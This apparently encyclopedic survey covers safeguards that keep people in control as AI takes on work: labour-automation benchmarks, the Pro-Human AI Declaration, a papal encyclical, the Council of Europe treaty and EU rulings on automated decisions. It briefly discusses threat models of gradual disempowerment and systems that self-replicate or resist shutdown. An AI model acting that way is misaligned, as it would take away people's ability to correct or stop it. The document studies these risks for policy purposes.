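# Safeguards against AI replacing or diminishing people: human control, transparency and democratic oversight

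## What replacing and diminishing people means, and what makes a safeguard enforceable

Safeguards against AI replacing or diminishing people are rules, contracts and institutions that keep people in charge of work, decisions and public life as artificial intelligence (AI) takes on tasks that only people used to do. They include laws that require a person to check a computer's decision, clauses in union contracts, court rulings, and public votes on AI projects. The worry behind them is widespread. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 52 percent of American workers worried about how AI would affect their jobs. Among those who already used AI at work, 42 percent expected it to reduce their future job opportunities, compared with 30 percent of those who did not use it. *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human*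 (Reisman, 2026) reports that a Pro-Human AI Coalition of more than 60 groups launched a few weeks before the 2026 American midterm elections. Campaigners have also set out their demands in a Pro-Human AI Declaration.

### Replacement and diminishment

Replacement means that an AI system takes over a job, role or decision from a person. For example, software now translates well and cheaply enough that employment of professional translators in the United States has begun to fall. The decline is modest so far, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, but forecasters expect it to continue.

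Diminishment is harder to see because people keep their place but lose skill, judgment, relationships or influence through the way an employer, an agency or they themselves use AI. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine it happening to aircraft mechanics, whose work takes vocational training and federal certification. The United States had 161,000 of them in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. In the example, an airline buys a tool with helmet cameras and thermal sensors that guides the wearer through each repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do it. The mechanic still has a job, but the airline no longer needs the mechanic's knowledge and has no reason to keep paying for it. A mechanic who only follows directions may also lose the ability to notice a wrong one, which matters because people tend to accept a machine's output even against other evidence (researchers call this automation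 bias). Diminishment can also be a stage on the way to replacement, as in this example, where the tool's developers hope eventually to have a robot do the repairs.

A law against AI layoffs might help the translator but would do nothing for the mechanic, who has not lost a job. Reisman extends the idea beyond work. He thinks social media has already weakened people's thinking and collective decisions, and that AI that serves people must also help them connect with one another.

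### What AI can already do for pay

Until recently, arguments about replacement rested mostly on forecasts. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests one part of the question, whether AI agents can do freelance work as well as professionals. An agent is a model that can operate software and carry out a long task by itself. The test uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis, most of them past commissions from online platforms. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The professionals reported spending a median of 11.5 hours on a project and a mean of almost 29. The agent receives the brief and the files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.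 The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the human's.

In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5 percent. Many failures were crude, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

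Some of the early rise in scores came from better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the first agents had one hour per project. The July tests allowed up to 24 hours and added another agent to criticize the draft. But a model that already had more time and software than the first agents still scored only 4 percent, so better models must account for much of the rise since then. Cost also matters. The Center for AI Safety capped its spending on Fable 5 at $150 a project, while the freelancers' median price was $200.

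The 41.3 percent figure does not show that AI can do that share of remote jobs, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with a client or belonging to a team, and they gave the agent everything it needed in a folder. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to change digital professions rather than abolish them, with workers spending less time on execution and more on delegating and checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found demand shifting between kinds of work, with larger budgets and more hours on AI-related projects. Still, clients now often have a real choice between a person and a machine for well-specified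 digital work, which they hardly had a year earlier.

### Steering AI towards helping workers

What clients and employers choose depends partly on what engineers build. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) distinguishes automation, in which a machine imitates what a person does and takes over the work, from augmentation, in which a machine lets people do things they could not do before. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The trap is that when machines imitate workers well, the workers lose economic and political bargaining power and become dependent on whoever controls the technology. Brynjolfsson thinks that augmentation creates more value in the end, but that technologists, executives and policy-makers all have too much incentive to automate.

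Acemoglu and colleagues turn this into a definition. A technology is pro-worker if it makes human skill and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns money when somebody needs it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers make about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, although both keep traffic from colliding, because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in three days. The authors then sort technologies into five kinds:

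- tools that make workers faster at what they already do;
- improvements to existing machines;
- automation;
- tools that let less expert people do experts' work;
- technologies that create new tasks.

Only new tasks fully pass the test. Fiber-optic networks required electricians to learn new skills, whereas a robot that installs cable would make some of their existing knowledge worthless. Such new work has been common. More than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

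The paper also predicts that AI will be better at collaborating with people than at replacing them, because an assistant doesn't have to be nearly flawless, as an automatic system does. That part of the case has weakened. When the paper appeared in February 2026, the top score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 percent, and within nine months it was ten times higher.

Acemoglu and colleagues accept much of the standard defence of automation, which is that it makes societies richer, lowers prices and frees people to do other work. Measuring blood sugar, for example, once took an expert, and automation made it cheap and easy for anyone with diabetes. But they are concerned about the workers who lose out. Cable installers replaced by a robot find that their expertise is worth little in their next job, while the gain is spread thinly across everyone who buys cabling.

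Definitions are a worse problem for lawmakers. The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, argues that the pro-worker test conflicts with itself, because spreading a capability makes it less scarce and so less valuable. He observes that schools do this too, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. He adds that a tool's effects are hard to predict, and that economists should first show what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the line between automation and augmentation "conceptually vague, empirically undertested", and asks why people contest the automation of office work after accepting it in factories. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that most real technologies mix several of their five kinds.

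The critics seem right that a statute cannot classify tools as either assisting or replacing people, since the same translation software can give a translator a first draft or let a publisher do without the translator. Their objection seems weaker for uses. A statute can attach a duty to a particular act, such as a dismissal or a refused loan, which is a more promising basis for regulation.

### Losing influence gradually

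The worry about bargaining power extends beyond wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity as a whole could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Companies have had to heed people because they needed workers and customers, and governments because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence has kept institutions more or less responsive, even where formal rights were weak. It shrinks as AI does more of the work, and each employer or ministry that replaces people may have good reasons of its own. Citizens could keep the vote but have less and less influence over what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, and that preventing it would take comprehensive regulation,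 international coordination and new basic research.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their power. That assumption is a real weak point, because chip factories, power grids and capital markets need a functioning society, and people who are losing their jobs can still vote. A disruption large enough to push most people aside might also stall the technology behind it. Nobody knows whether the stall or the loss of power would come first, and a stall halfway would still leave many people without leverage. If Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, protecting one occupation at a time will miss part of the loss, because it falls on citizens as a group.

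### Kinds of safeguard

Human oversight means somebody has the job of watching an AI system and can correct or stop it. Human review is narrower, because a person examines a single output, such as the rejection of an application, before or after anyone acts on it. A formal right to intervene is not enough to make either effective. People have meaningful human control only when they have the authority, information, time and skill to change what a system does. Oversight can even diminish skilled workers, if their jobs shrink to watching a screen.

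A reserved task is one that the law requires a human, often a licensed one, to do. Software may help but may not replace the person. An outright ban forbids a use of AI no matter who supervises it. Both measures address replacement more directly than oversight does, but they give up whatever the machine would have done better.

A transparency duty is a legal obligation to tell users, affected people, regulators or the public something about an AI system or its use. Disclosure alone does not prevent harm, but without it, someone rejected by software may never learn that there was anything to contest. Democratic oversight lets voters, elected bodies or the chosen representatives of those affected make decisions about AI, and it comes closest to addressing the fear of gradual disempowerment.

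The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, combined several of these ideas in its *AI principles*, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024. The principles include human oversight, information that lets people challenge a system's output, and ways to override or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. They have been influential, and by May 2023 governments had reported more than 1,000 policy initiatives in line with them, across more than 70 jurisdictions. But they establish no inspector or penalties, so a worker or patient can do little with the principles alone.

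### Five questions about enforcement

A safeguard is enforceable to the extent that it specifies who owes the duty, what triggers it, what evidence shows compliance, who can check and complain, and what follows a breach.

A hypothetical law says only, "A human must be in the loop." A bank uses software to score loan applications, and a clerk looks at each score and clicks to confirm it. The clerk confirms 300 scores in an eight-hour day, an average of 96 seconds each. The table lists what the law leaves open, alongside fuller wording that would settle it.

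| Question | What the one-sentence law leaves open | A wording that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | The software company, the bank or the clerk | The bank |
| What triggers it? | Every application, only refusals, or only decisions without a clerk | Any refusal of an application that software has scored |
| What evidence shows compliance? | A click, a signature, a minimum time or a record of reasons | Written reasons from a loan officer who has read the file and has authority to approve the loan |
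| Who can check and complain? | A regulator, the applicant, the clerk's union or nobody | The banking regulator may inspect the records, and the applicant may demand a copy and sue |
| What follows a breach? | A fine, a new decision, damages or nothing | The refusal is void, and the bank owes the applicant a fixed sum |

The bank has an easy defense under the short version, because a human was in the loop. With its log of 300 clicks, it can prove that somebody was present, but not that anybody thought about an application. A regulator might ask how often clerks overrule the software, but a rate near zero could mean either that the software is excellent or that the clerks are inattentive. If the law covers only decisions that software makes alone, the bank can call the score a recommendation and avoid the duty entirely.

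An applicant who does not know that software scored the application has no reason to object, so the review duty depends on a transparency duty that the one-sentence law lacks. If only a regulator can enforce the law, enforcement also depends on that regulator's budget and priorities. A private right of action removes that dependence by letting a harmed person sue, but the applicant then needs the money and patience for a lawsuit.

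The longer wording still guarantees only a procedure. A loan officer with full authority to approve the loan can read the file and still write down reasons that merely repeat the software's score. A court reading those reasons would struggle to tell whether the officer agreed with the score or deferred to it.

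## The Pro-Human AI Declaration, the papal encyclical and the Council of Europe

Before lawmakers can use the five questions to draft a rule, they have to decide what it should protect. In 2026 a group of American campaigners, the Catholic Church and a body of European parliamentarians each published an answer. All three want people to keep control of AI, and none trusts a few companies to exercise that control for everyone else. Europe also has a treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. It is the only one of these texts that can create legal duties, but it leaves governments a lot of discretion.

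### How the Declaration came about

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought church leaders, trade unionists, conservative commentators and progressive activists to New Orleans from January 26 to 28, 2026. According to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), they came to ratify a statement that members of the group had drafted over several workshops. The institute published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on March 4.

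People and groups that rarely appear together signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Signers include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Others are the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of the three economists who proposed the pro-worker test. By early December 2026 the website listed 908 people and 313 organizations. The variety of signers is more impressive than their number, since the organizations range from national unions to small businesses and a few appear twice.

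In the version that the Future of Life Institute dated to the New Orleans meeting, a line above the principles says that the signers "agree with the spirit" of what follows, so neither Bannon nor Rice has endorsed any particular clause. Some organizations put their reservations in writing. The Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for a more open internet, signed in "strong support" of the vision but added that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work.

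The Future of Life Institute backed the launch with an advertising campaign costing up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The campaign group Ekō then turned the text into a public petition. In one version, *Say No To Reckless AI*, Ekō asks people to support AI that serves humanity "rather than replacing or diminishing people".

### What the 33 principles ask for

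The Declaration has five parts. The first, on keeping humans in charge, begins with the principle that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". They should also have the authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe and override those systems. The word "capacity" is useful because the bank clerk with 96 seconds per application would lack it. But a bank's directors satisfy the first principle when they choose to hand lending decisions to software, even if no applicant had a say, because "humans" is a looser term.

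This part also demands that powerful systems have an off-switch that lets human operators shut them down promptly. Developers must not build systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. If a system is highly autonomous and it is not obvious that people could control it, an independent body with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override" must review it before development starts. This is unusually early for a review. With no system to test, the body would have to judge the developer's plans for how much computing power to use, what the system will do unsupervised, and how anyone would stop it.

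The second part of the Declaration covers concentrated power. It opposes AI monopolies and government bailouts of AI companies, and it calls for the gains from AI to be shared broadly. It also demands "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree" for decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life. Another principle warns against developments that would irreversibly limit humanity's control over its own future. These two principles are the closest the Declaration comes to the fear of gradual disempowerment.

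The third part covers family, friendship and childhood. It says companies must not exploit children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and must test chatbots before release for known harms such as increased suicidal thoughts, much as drug makers test medicines. AI must also identify itself as artificial, which some legislatures already require by law. The fourth part rules out legal personhood for AI and gives people rights over their data. One sentence in it addresses diminishment directly, saying that designers should make systems that "empower, rather than enfeeble their users".

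The last part covers responsibility. A company must not be able to use the AI it deploys to avoid responsibility. Developers and deployers must be liable for defects, for misrepresenting what a system can do and for inadequate safety controls, and the time limit for suing must allow for harms that emerge slowly. Executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. AI that does the work of a doctor, lawyer, therapist or financial adviser must meet the duties of that profession, including informed consent and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

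The Declaration opens by condemning a "race to replace", but it offers little to workers whose employers are about to replace them. None of its 33 principles requires notice, consultation, retraining or severance pay. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the largest American union federation, seems to have noticed this gap. It attached its own statement calling for stronger bargaining rights, a voice for workers in AI research and development, and technology that does not lead to "the displacement of workers". California's 2026 laws on firing, nursing and teaching address that concern more directly than the Declaration does.

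### Three principles and the five questions

The table shows how much three of the principles leave open.

| Question | Off-switch | Democratic support for major transitions | Liability of developers and deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Unstated, though presumably the developer | Companies and governments, since neither may decide alone | Developers and deployers, with no rule for dividing the blame |
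| What triggers it? | A "powerful" system, without a definition | A decision about AI's role in "transforming" work, society or civic life | A defect, a misrepresentation or inadequate safety controls |
| What evidence shows compliance? | A mechanism that works "promptly", without a test or a time limit | Unstated: it could be a statute, a referendum or an opinion poll | Unstated, though independent safety standards could supply a benchmark |
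| Who can check and complain? | Unstated | Unstated | Presumably the injured person, in court |
| What follows a breach? | Unstated | Unstated | Legal liability, plus criminal penalties for executives in the gravest cases |

The off-switch principle is difficult to apply to models that anyone can download, although it looks like the simplest of the three. People who run copies can turn off their own, but nobody can turn off all of them. The wording allows a developer to argue that this satisfies the principle, since every operator has a switch. It also allows a critic to argue that the principle rules out publishing powerful models at all.

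Liability does best because courts have long experience of deciding what counts as a defect and who has suffered from one.

Vagueness is less of a fault in a founding statement than in a statute. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not legally binding in 1948, but governments later wrote treaties that gave much of it legal force. Vagueness also probably made the coalition possible. A precise liability clause would likely have put off some signatories, as the Project Liberty Institute's note suggests. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, whom Energy Daily quoted at the launch, took pride in "a very clear alternative" with such broad backing. The declaration does set a clear direction, but somebody still had to turn it into precise provisions.

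### Turning the principles into rules

The institute began this work in May 2026 with a framework called *A Better Path for AI*. Donline (2026), the blog of a computer consultancy that signed the Declaration, lists the framework's four components.

The first ties responsibility to autonomy, so that the market favors controllable tools over agents that act alone. Suppose a freight company can choose between software that drafts bookings for a clerk to approve and an agent that books and pays by itself. If the law attaches more liability to the agent, its maker needs more insurance and has to charge more, which makes the drafting software more competitive. This avoids some of the trouble of having officials classify products as assisting or replacing people, although a court would still have to judge how autonomous a product is. It may also do little for the clerk if approving bookings becomes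 a formality.

The second component is a tiered system of assurance, in which oversight becomes stricter as capability and risk rise. The third uses control over computing power to block superintelligence while allowing other AI development. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which are relatively easy to count. The last is a vision of "Tool AI" that remains under human control and can still compete commercially.

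Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, had laid the groundwork in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which calls for people to "close the gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AGI usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The Future of Life Institute instead uses it to mean *autonomous* general intelligence, and argues that a machine can fully replace people only when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be far better at it than any biologist, but it cannot run a laboratory or decide what to study next. On this view, developers can greatly advance one or two of these properties, and the danger lies in combining all three.

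In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast about the framework, Aguirre also argues for access limits, guardrails outside the AI system, and international cooperation. Access limits prevent some uses in advance, whereas liability makes someone pay if a product does damage. The framework needs both because liability is a weak deterrent against harms that no company could afford to compensate.

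The most concrete result so far is a model bill from July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). American states already have product liability laws, under which people can sue the makers of defective goods. AI developers argue that these laws don't cover their models, and courts are unsure. The bill would settle this by treating the models of frontier companies, which build the most capable systems, as products. Liability is also why a coalition worried about jobs and families cares so much about AI personhood. If a model were a legal person, its maker could try to pass the blame to it. Unlike most of the 33 principles, the bill specifies who can be sued, what makes them liable and which court can hear the case, but a legislature still has to pass it.

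The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate organization, though its founders include Aguirre, Frank McCourt of Project Liberty and Tomicah Tillemann. Tillemann signed the Declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute and now runs the coalition. The coalition's website describes five lines of work: coordinating policy, designing a "pro-human AI stack" (the layers of software that AI services run on), working with countries other than the United States and China, testing campaign messages, and building demand for better products.

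### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The Declaration would prohibit the development of superintelligence, usually defined as AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that this "can be done safely and controllably". The sentence comes almost unchanged from the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in 2025, but the Statement required consensus that it "will be done" safely. The Declaration's 2026 wording is easier to satisfy. A scientist who believes that a patient laboratory could build superintelligence safely, but expects that laboratories racing each other would not, could agree that it "can" be done safely without agreeing that it "will" be.

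Critics have good reason to doubt that such a ban would work as written. The Declaration does not define superintelligence or specify whose consensus counts and which public must agree. A ban on development must also take effect before superintelligence exists, so regulators would need a proxy, and the obvious one is the amount of computing power used in training. The United States and China would both have to accept a cap on that computing power. Because neither trusts the other, each would want to track chips and verify how they are used. Better training methods also get more out of the same chips, so a fixed cap would gradually become less effective unless governments lowered it or restricted some research as well.

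The campaigners answer that the alternative is worse. The Center for Humane Technology, which signed the Declaration, includes internationally agreed limits among its principles in *The AI Roadmap*. It blames the present race on the belief that "if we don't build it, someone else will", which can drive companies and countries forward even when none of them wants the outcome. An agreement that binds all of them would remove that excuse. At the United Nations in September 2026, world leaders called for reining in the race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but added that the situation was urgent and required practical solutions. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed capability limits of their own, so the industry's opponents are no longer the only ones proposing them.

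Another criticism is that the campaign would deprive people of the benefits of innovation. Siefring, in *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, takes the worries about dignity, jobs and agency seriously but objects to the label "pro-human". He asks whether being pro-human means slowing innovation until the risks are gone, or shaping new tools so that they expand what people can do. Aguirre would choose the second too, since Tool AI is meant to do that. They disagree more about systems that are highly capable and autonomous. If such a system could find a cure years before scientists with good tools, some patients would be harmed by the delay. The Declaration's supporters think the risk justifies that harm, but the text never mentions it.

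### What the polls measured

Campaigners believe they can already measure public buy-in. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely American voters, which the institute sponsored, on February 19 and 20, 2026. Respondents chose between two visions. In Statement A, AI serves people and does not replace them, humans stay in charge, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies answer for harms. In Statement B, progress moves fast, government avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Eighty percent chose Statement A and 10 percent chose Statement B. Statement A had the support of 89 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 73 percent of Donald Trump's.

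The survey also asked about single principles:

| Proposal | Agree |
|---|---|
| Humans should have authority and capacity to understand, guide, limit and override AI | 85% |
| Powerful systems must have a shutdown mechanism | 83% |
| Highly autonomous systems need independent review before development | 77% |
| Developers and deployers should be liable for defects and inadequate safety controls | 73% |
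| No superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 69% |

The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 3.1, and the difference is presumably due to how heavily the pollsters weighted the answers. Even with the larger margin, sampling error could not account for a 70-point lead.

The wording is a bigger reason for caution. Statement A bundles at least six popular things, so a parent who cares only about chatbots and children would pick it and count as a supporter of human control in general. Statement B offers nothing comparable, such as cheaper medicine or higher wages. The single-principle questions avoid the bundling but don't mention drawbacks, and few people will object to an off-switch without being told what drawbacks it might have. The ban on superintelligence drew the least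 support of the five proposals in the table, although only 9 percent opposed it and the remaining 22 percent took no side.

Other poll figures are harder to assess. G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human* reports that Aguirre told the New Orleans meeting that 95 percent of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated. The institute's June newsletter, Future of Life Institute's *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, mentions a national poll in which 82 percent supported government review of the strongest models before release, but gives neither the sample nor the question. Together, the polls make it hard to believe that American voters want AI companies left unregulated. They are much weaker evidence that voters would accept a particular law after its opponents had explained its drawbacks.

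### The encyclical: who chooses the values?

Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, on May 25, 2026. In it, he called for robust regulation of AI and asked developers to work for the common good rather than profit, as PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* (2026) reported. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the letter as an echo of the Declaration and also announced more than $1.5 million for religious projects on AI.

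Paragraphs 102 to 110 of the encyclical are the most relevant to safeguards. Leo wants identifiable people to bear responsibility at each stage of making and using an AI system. This answers the first of the five questions and addresses a common way of avoiding responsibility. When software wrongly refuses someone a loan, the developer can blame the bank's settings, the bank can blame the model, and the clerk can say the score came from a machine. If each stage has a named person, the applicant at least knows whom to contact first. Leo also wants independent oversight, because people who profit from a system are poor judges of it.

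Leo also argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals and values that people give them, is not enough if a small group chooses the values. A model could follow its developer's instructions perfectly while advising a billion people on work, health and politics. It would be a technical success, but the people who wrote the instructions would have an influence over public life that no voter gave them. Better engineering would only make that influence more dependable. Alignment research is still useful, since a democracy also needs AI systems that can be steered, but Leo's argument means that a company cannot settle the question of control on its own.

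Some people in the industry agree. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, appeared with the pope at the launch and acknowledged that AI companies work under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. Wagman (2026) adds in *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described AI companies as the next tier of risk. These admissions carry some weight because they run against the speakers' commercial interest, but they do not transfer any authority to anyone else.

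Someone wronged by an algorithm cannot enforce the encyclical in court either. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), Catholics have a moral duty to act on what the pope proclaims, in whatever way suits their role, and a Catholic executive or legislator may take that duty seriously.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

If a few people should not choose the values, elected bodies are the obvious alternative. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, has a Parliamentary Assembly whose members come from national parliaments. A report to the Assembly in June 2026 called for democratic oversight throughout an AI system's life. Parliaments usually consider a technology only after it is in use, when companies have invested in it and agencies depend on it. Oversight throughout a system's life would let them intervene during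 design, and again when the system changes or is due for replacement. The report came with a draft resolution, which becomes the Assembly's position only if members vote for it. Even then, it does not bind governments.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law can bind the countries that join it. The Council of Europe adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Countries outside Europe may join, and the United States and Israel signed on the first day, along with the United Kingdom and the European Union.

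Countries that join the treaty take on several duties:

- **Transparency and oversight:** they must have requirements suited to the context and the risk, including for identifying content that AI has generated.
- **Remedies:** where a system could significantly affect human rights, people must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and must have an authority to complain to.
- **Notice:** people should know, where appropriate, that they are dealing with a machine and not a person.
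- **Risk management:** governments must provide for the assessment of risks, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.
- **Public consultation:** they must seek to ensure that important questions about AI receive public discussion, "as appropriate".

The duty on remedies would help the loan applicant more than a law that requires only a human in the loop. The duty on consultation is much weaker. It falls well short of the Declaration's demand for democratic support, because a government could hold a hearing and then go ahead as planned.

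The Council of Europe's treaty fully covers public authorities and private companies acting on their behalf, but it lets each country choose how to treat other private companies. A government may either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. It must declare its choice and can change the declaration later. Someone refused by a welfare agency therefore has firmer protection than someone refused by a bank, even if the agency and the bank used the same software.

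The treaty also excludes national defense, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Independent review before development, which the Declaration calls for, would therefore need a different law.

Governments do most of the monitoring. Each country must report to a Conference of the Parties, which represents the member countries, within two years of joining the treaty and regularly after that. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone. Each country must also have its own independent and effective way to oversee compliance, which will matter more to most people than the conference. The treaty doesn't create a court. The European Court of Human Rights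 hears individual complaints under an older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights.

The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and its duties then bind only the signatories that have ratified it. Until a government ratifies the treaty and, where its constitution requires, writes the duties into national law, a refused applicant has the same rights as before the government signed.

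## The European Union's rules on human oversight

Unlike the Declaration and the treaty, European Union (EU) law places detailed duties on private companies and has regulators that can fine them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design and run high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, allows only a human to dismiss someone who works through an app. For now, most people have to rely on the GDPR, because the AI Act's oversight duties do not start until December 2027 and most governments missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law.

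### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan or lost income is significant enough, but an algorithm's choice of advertisement generally is not. The right applies whether the software is a neural network or a simple rule that closes an account when a rating falls too low.

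Under the article's three exceptions, a company may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the first and third, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, also lists human intervention among the possible safeguards. If no exception applies, the company should not have automated the decision at all, so the right to human intervention belongs mainly to people about whom software may lawfully decide.

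Employers can't easily use the exceptions for consent and necessity. Consent has to be freely given, and a worker who would lose shifts by refusing can hardly give it freely. A company that could have had somebody check its decisions will also struggle to show that automation was necessary.

The easier way to avoid Article 22 is to involve a person, because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The person must take a real part in the decision, but the company has an incentive to spend as little as it can on adding one. In 2023 two courts had to decide how much human involvement is enough.

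### SCHUFA: a score as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer who was refused a loan because of a SCHUFA score asked the agency how it had calculated the score and demanded that it erase data. A court in Wiesbaden heard the dispute and asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

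SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. If the judges had agreed, borrowers could not have got an explanation from either of them. SCHUFA knew how the score was calculated but would not have had to explain it, because it would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the bank could not explain the calculation because it had never seen it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, so it did not need to establish what any particular bank employee was thinking. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22 of the GDPR. The Court also read the article as a prohibition, so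 people are protected even if they never invoke it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

After this ruling, a bank that nearly always refuses applicants with low scores gains little by calling the score a recommendation. The judges did not say what percentage of low scorers a bank must refuse before it counts as drawing strongly on the score. A bank that lends to one low scorer in five could argue that it does not, and a refused applicant has no way of knowing the bank's figures.

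Later cases have built on the ruling or on the same article. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' sites. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists both cases.

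### Uber and Ola: what the reviewers did

Three drivers from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, after it closed their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Unlike SCHUFA, Uber could cite human review. It said that a risk team in Kraków had examined the software's findings, and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed permanently. The first court to hear the case accepted this.

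On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in a translation by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. Uber had described a procedure, but the judges wanted to know what the team had done in these cases. The company had not shown that anyone heard the drivers before closing their accounts, or what qualifications the reviewers had. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the court had no example or number of cases in which the team contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and then based its decision on that conversation. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, although people had signed off on them.

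The drivers won largely because Uber could not document its reviews. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on the company, since only the company has the records. But a company could do better in a later case by keeping fuller files, even if its reviewers were no more careful.

The drivers also had difficulty proving that a decision affected them enough. In 2021 the lower court rejected most of their claims about how Uber matched them with passengers and how Ola, a rival company, profiled them and assigned trips. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the exception was Ola's automatic penalties and deductions, which took money from a driver when the software classified a ride as invalid. That loss was easy to see, whereas a driver challenging trip assignment would have to show which rides had gone to someone else.

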